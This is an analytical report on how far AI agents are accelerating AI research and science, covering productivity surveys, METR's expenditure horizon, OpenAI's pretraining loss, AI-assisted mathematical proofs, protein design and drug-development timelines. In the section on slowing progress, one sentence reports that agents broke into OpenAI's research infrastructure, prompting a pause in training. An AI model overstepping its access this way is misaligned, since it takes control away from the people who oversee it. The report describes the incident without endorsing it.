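Part of the gap is probably exaggeration. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the developers who had felt faster while AI was slowing them down. People can also truthfully report a huge gain by counting work that would not have been worth doing by hand, such as making a chart for every minor experiment.

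But both figures could be accurate. Suppose agents make half of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to test, takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 1/24 + 1/2, or 54%, of its former time, so it is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the process would be only twice as fast. A further rise in self-reported productivity would therefore add little speed until agents sped up the other half too.

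The 12-fold figure is for the newest model, but the benchmark trend covers a year in which most staff used weaker ones. Any benefit from the newest model will mostly appear in systems that Anthropic hasn't finished yet.

Code output gives another, somewhat less subjective estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's total output has more than doubled, if a line of code is still as useful as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other work could not be reduced, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to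 test. If researchers keep dividing their time equally between coding and other work, which is a common assumption, eight times the code means √8, or 2.8, times the research.

The proviso about the value of a line of code is the weak point. A commenter on Kwa's note writes that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with him. Even if each researcher's output has nearly tripled, progress may have only doubled if the supply of chips hasn't tripled too.

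### More agent work than human work at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 account measures research inputs more than outputs. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, a ratio that had been below one until June. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to iXBT. These figures measure running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem.

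People still direct much of the work. They intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credit people with most of the key ideas, though one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the models at picking worthwhile ideas, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

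Some changes are more ordinary and more convincing. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although researchers had far more chips to run them on.

Heavy use of agents has had a smaller visible effect on OpenAI's results than on Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the index and from overlapping periods. Still, if heavy use of agents reliably doubled the pace of progress, OpenAI's results should show a larger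 speedup. Either Anthropic is well ahead in using agents for research, or something particular to its models or its index accounts for part of its 1.9-fold speedup.

OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

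### How far agents get on their own

METR's expenditure horizon measures what agents contribute without human steering. It is the largest budget at which an agent is better value than a person. On the speedrun, it ranged from $0 to $3,300. The top figure is little more than 1% of the roughly $250,000 worth of labour that people had put into the speedrun since 2024. METR concluded that agents working alone had hardly affected progress on this problem.

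The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, which METR set at $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. At $1,000, the horizon of the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, falls from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The agents spent 70 to 90% of most budgets on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, because METR had given them constant access to 32 chips. Cheaper experiments would have lowered the cost of each gain, but METR thinks they wouldn't have led to many more gains.

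METR compares finding improvements to picking apples from a tree. An agent can reach only certain kinds, such as better settings for how long each stage of training lasts. It finds those quickly and cheaply, and spending more then brings very little, so a company can't get ten improvements just by running the agent ten times. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its solution, most of them small variations on the same few settings. People work more slowly but can find improvements the agent can't, so beyond a certain budget they are better value.

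One sign to watch for is an agent whose returns fall off no faster than a person's. A company should then not switch back to people at any budget, so there is no longer an expenditure horizon. METR notes that many definitions would count AI research as automated if this became true across the whole field. The models it tested are several months old, and newer ones may well do better. But going from $3,300 to no limit requires agents to find new kinds of improvement, not just find the old kinds faster.

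### A sudden improvement in pretraining

OpenAI's data on pretraining are the newest evidence of acceleration. The company tests how well each base model predicts the next token in OpenAI's own code, some of which it holds back from training. It measures this by the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

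| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

The last column shows the geometric average that each loss implies. Seemingly small differences here accompanied very large differences in what the models could do, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

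The loss has fallen much more steeply in 2026 than in the years before, whereas scaling laws predict that its fall should slow. In their usual form, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed fraction of the gap between the loss and some floor. If that fraction is 10%, the first tenfold increase removes 10% of the original gap, the next removes 9%, and so on. The loss can fall faster only if computing power grows much faster or methods improve.

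Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to automation. The curve is therefore good evidence that progress in pretraining hadn't run out, but weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own research. He does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks pretraining could see an avalanche of AI-made advances as soon as 2027, as mathematics has, although he grants that deep learning relies more on experiments. Those experiments require training runs, which checking a proof does not, so the supply of chips could still limit progress.

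The measurement has weaknesses. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI held back only a small amount of text. Some of the early models also divided text into tokens differently from later ones, which can change the loss even if ability stays the same. Loss on code isn't a measure of general usefulness either. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became vastly more useful. So a steep fall in the loss needn't bring an equally steep rise in what agents can do at work.

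### What faster progress would mean by 2036

If progress stays at double its former rate, agents will be as capable at the end of 2031 as they would otherwise have been at the end of 2036. They would reach that level in the summer of 2034 at METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the former rate, and in the spring of 2030 at 3 times. Even the low figure brings forward the date at which agents can do most computer-based work by two years or more, which is a considerable change for a forecast that depends on agents taking over more than half of all labour.

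On present evidence, progress is more likely to keep doubling at a steady rate than to explode. The returns to research effort could be above or below the threshold for an explosion, agents working alone still run out of improvements quickly, and growth in computing power will probably slow at about the time research becomes fully automated. In February, Kwa used a simple forecasting model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research by around 2032. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive step in 2027, when the supply of chips will still be growing fast. Mainly for this reason, its early date affects the size of the change as well as its timing.

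Companies and governments could also slow AI progress on purpose. In September Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, did not. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to train models past a set level of loss until they can monitor them properly. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks from late July, after agents broke into its research infrastructure. But when it later withheld chips from Astra, its researchers soon found other uses for many of them, so limiting one model may slow overall progress less than it appears to.

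Faster research would give firms better agents sooner, but it wouldn't be enough to spread them through the economy, because firms would still need time to rewrite their procedures, build robots or obtain licences. If agents otherwise expected in 2036 arrived in 2031, firms would have five extra years to put them to use. A young software company could rebuild itself around them by 2036, but a hospital group that needs a decade would still be about halfway through.

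## Whether agents speed up the rest of science

Mathematics suits agents even better than AI research does, since it needs no experiments and a program can check a finished proof. In autumn 2026, AI systems helped settle several of the field's most famous open problems within a few weeks. Biologists and chemists have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse, and agents have changed their work much less so far.

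### Three proofs

Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it states that a wave can focus sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment it is much less focused. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions by 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions by 2025. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) describes how highly mathematicians regarded the Kakeya proof.

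OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles Kakeya in every dimension. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the key was a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, a day later, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People built the surrounding theory over decades and still have to explain the proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

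The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, implies that a quantum computer can't read exponentially less of its input than an ordinary one unless the problem has special structure. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that David Turturean, a researcher at the startup Physical Superintelligence, built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, gave it the problem and checked what it produced. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof built on earlier work by three mathematicians, added a new inequality and passed a check in Lean. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, considered the proof correct before he fully understood it.

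The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly prime numbers occur. Claude tried to prove it in August 2026 and failed, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result about the same function. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began serious work with Claude on 6 October. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that they tried several approaches before a combination of methods worked on 15 November. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude proposed and developed arguments, some in areas he didn't know well. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

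He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### Why cheap checking helped

The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to referee by hand. Two independent programs checked it, one in about 3 minutes and the other in about 28. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, a team of referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct.

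Lean can't check whether someone has proved the right theorem, so people still have to read the theorem's statement. The statement is only a few lines long, and experts had already vetted a version in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* lists the other checks: that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that separate checking programs accepted the logic. A proof can pass these checks even if it is messy, and Alpöge admits that his Lean code is "full of garbage".

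Fast checking also helps during the search for a proof, because a system that writes each step in Lean can discard a wrong argument within seconds and try another, without waiting for a mathematician.

Checking is only part of the explanation. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified the proof themselves. One of them, Thomas Bloom, explains in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* why people had missed it. They would have had to spend a long time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, translate his construction into algebraic number theory and know a specialised part of that field. The model had the persistence and breadth of knowledge to do all four. Both would also be useful in sciences where answers are harder to check.

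The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. People solved one of them in 26 years, and AI systems then helped solve two within three months, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Progress on well-defined mathematical problems has probably already sped up more than tenfold, but human understanding hasn't kept up. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof and that he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Counting famous problems also leaves out the work of posing new ones, where Ord sees little sign of AI.

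### Laboratory results

Many modern drugs are proteins that attach to a chosen target. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated three-dimensional shapes for the new proteins. A specialised biology model then proposed a sequence of chemical building blocks for each shape, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory and that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

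The successes were unevenly spread, with one target accounting for 18 of the 35 and another for just one. At the average success rate of 11%, a laboratory that tests 30 designs has a 97% chance of at least one success. If Onava divided its tests equally among the targets, the success rate for the hardest was about 1 in 64, and 30 tests would give only a 38% chance.

Researchers already had tools for designing proteins. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher success rates than its own study did, though the two may have filtered their designs and defined binding differently. The advance is that a general model can do much of the work and switch tasks when someone changes the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* notes that coordinating several specialised models takes considerable expertise.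 An agent that designs proteins could also read the literature and analyse the test results.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. There is some evidence against this. For one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. Still, a protein that binds in a test tube may be useless or harmful in a patient.

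FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, used agents at an earlier stage, to choose a treatment to test. Its Robin system proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports that people ran the laboratory experiments. The results supported the idea in cells, but they did not show that the drug saves patients' sight. However, doctors in Japan have prescribed ripasudil for years, so much of the safety testing is already done.

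Agents can now produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of agents that analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. They proposed biological mechanisms, and testing even a few of these in animals could take months.

Agents are also much worse at running a whole research project than at proving a theorem. R&D World describes a July experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were slow to abandon dead ends.

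### A drug project when ideas and designs take no time

The table shows roughly how long a new drug takes. The figures for trials, approval and the total follow the industry averages in *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010). The split of the first five and a half years is a rough guess, because design and laboratory work overlap.

| Stage | Typical years | If ideas and designs take no time |
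|---|---|---|
| Idea: choose a target in the body | 1 | 0 |
| Design: find a molecule that acts on it | 2 | 0 |
| Laboratory work, including animal tests | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Trials in people | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Approval | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 10.5 |

Even if thinking took no time, the total time would fall by only 22%. A project that began in January 2027 would then reach patients in mid-2037. At this pace, a drug would have to enter trials by the end of 2028 to reach patients by the end of 2036.

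Finding better drug candidates could matter more than finding them faster, because most drugs that enter trials fail. In the same averages, 54% pass the first phase of trials, 34% of those pass the second and 70% of those pass the third, and regulators approve 91% of the rest. Overall, 11.7% are approved, so companies need about 8.5 candidates for each approved drug. If AI doubled the success rate in the second phase, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many drugs, although each would take as long as before.

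The second phase of clinical trials is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Many candidates fail there because their target matters little for the disease, and even a protein that binds perfectly to such a target will fail. Systems like Robin, which help choose what to try, could therefore do more for medicine than better protein design, though trials are needed to show whether they choose well.

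If every candidate succeeded, the same number of candidates would yield 8.5 times as many drugs. That is close to the tenfold acceleration that Amodei suggested for biology and medicine, but no company will approach a perfect success rate, and the extra drugs would come years later.

Trials can be shorter, though. If a drug has twice the effect, researchers need about a quarter as many patients to detect it. Covid vaccines went from design to emergency use within a year, because governments paid companies to overlap the stages and infections were so common that results came quickly. But researchers can't find out in one year whether a drug slows dementia over five years.

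### What happens to scientists' output

Scientists who use AI say it saves them a lot of time. OpenAI analysed more than 580,000 messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and surveyed 251 scientists. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that those surveyed thought ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast. They estimated that programming would take almost three times as long without it. About 45% also had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The participants had applied for free access, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists, and METR's trial with programmers is a reason to distrust such estimates.

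Even if the estimates are right, a scientist who does half of the week's work twice as fast can raise output by only a third.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AI may not have caused most of the threefold difference. Much of the AI was machine learning that predates ChatGPT. This kind of machine learning works best where data are already plentiful, which would draw scientists towards the same topics.

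For *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers searched about two million preprints for AI-written text and compared authors' output before and after they began using chatbots. Output rose by about a third in physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half in biology and the social sciences. Polished writing used to be a sign of a good paper, but among AI-assisted papers it became a sign of a weaker one. The number of papers is therefore a worse measure of progress than it was.

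Researchers who used chatbots also cited a wider range of earlier work, which goes against the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. The Erdős disproof also suggests that AI can widen research, since it applied number theory to a geometry problem where few people would have tried it. Agents could widen science if researchers ask them for unlikely connections, but they could narrow it if thousands of researchers ask the same model for a promising topic.

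### Harder ideas, more researchers

If agents greatly increased the amount of good research, progress would probably rise by less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that American research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the economy, progress per researcher halved about every 13 years.

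In the research feedback equation, where growth equals research effort times *A*^(−β), these figures imply a β of about 3 for the technology of the whole economy, which is much less favourable than the estimates for AI software. The table shows the effect of a single, lasting jump in research effort if technology had been improving at 1% a year beforehand.

| Research effort multiplied by | Technology after ten years (start = 1) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate after ten years |
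|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 3.14 | 100% | 3.2% |

A hundredfold jump in research effort produces a very large burst of growth at first, but after ten years growth is barely faster than with a tenfold jump. To hold growth at 10% a year, research effort would have to rise tenfold at once and then by a third every year, reaching about 170 times today's level after ten years.

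No human workforce could grow like that, but a workforce of agents might. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so the hundred million agents in the earlier electricity example would give each of them 11 assistants working around the clock. If each agent worked several times as fast as a person, research labour could grow 170-fold before 2036. The finding that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't rule out a transformation.

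Laboratory work is the more serious obstacle, because research effort in the equation includes experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking only doubles research effort. Technology would then improve by 17% in ten years, compared with 9% without agents. A forecast of faster science therefore depends at least as much on how quickly people can build automated laboratories and how often simulations can replace experiments as on how clever the agents become.

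### From discovery to output

Agents could transform science while economic growth stays ordinary. Mathematics has already changed a great deal without any visible effect on economic output. OpenAI published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis alongside the local smoothing proof. Computer scientists had long used that hypothesis to argue that many problems have no fast solution. Faster algorithms may exist for some of those problems, but someone has to find them, and they may not be practical.

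Medicine could change many lives while adding little to economic growth. If medicines make up 2% of spending and the quantity people use doubles over ten years, the increase adds about 0.14 percentage points a year to growth.

Discoveries also take a long time to reach the economy. James Adams estimated in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990) that academic research took about 20 years to raise productivity in American manufacturing. Researchers showed how to edit genes with CRISPR in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. Agents can shorten the part of this delay that comes from people not knowing about each other's work, but they can do less about the years it takes to build a factory or watch for side effects.

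The delay between a discovery and its use is shortest for software. A company can deploy a better algorithm in all its data centres within weeks. But if agents found a much better battery material in 2032, engineers would still have to learn to make it cheaply, and the first large factories might not open until 2036.
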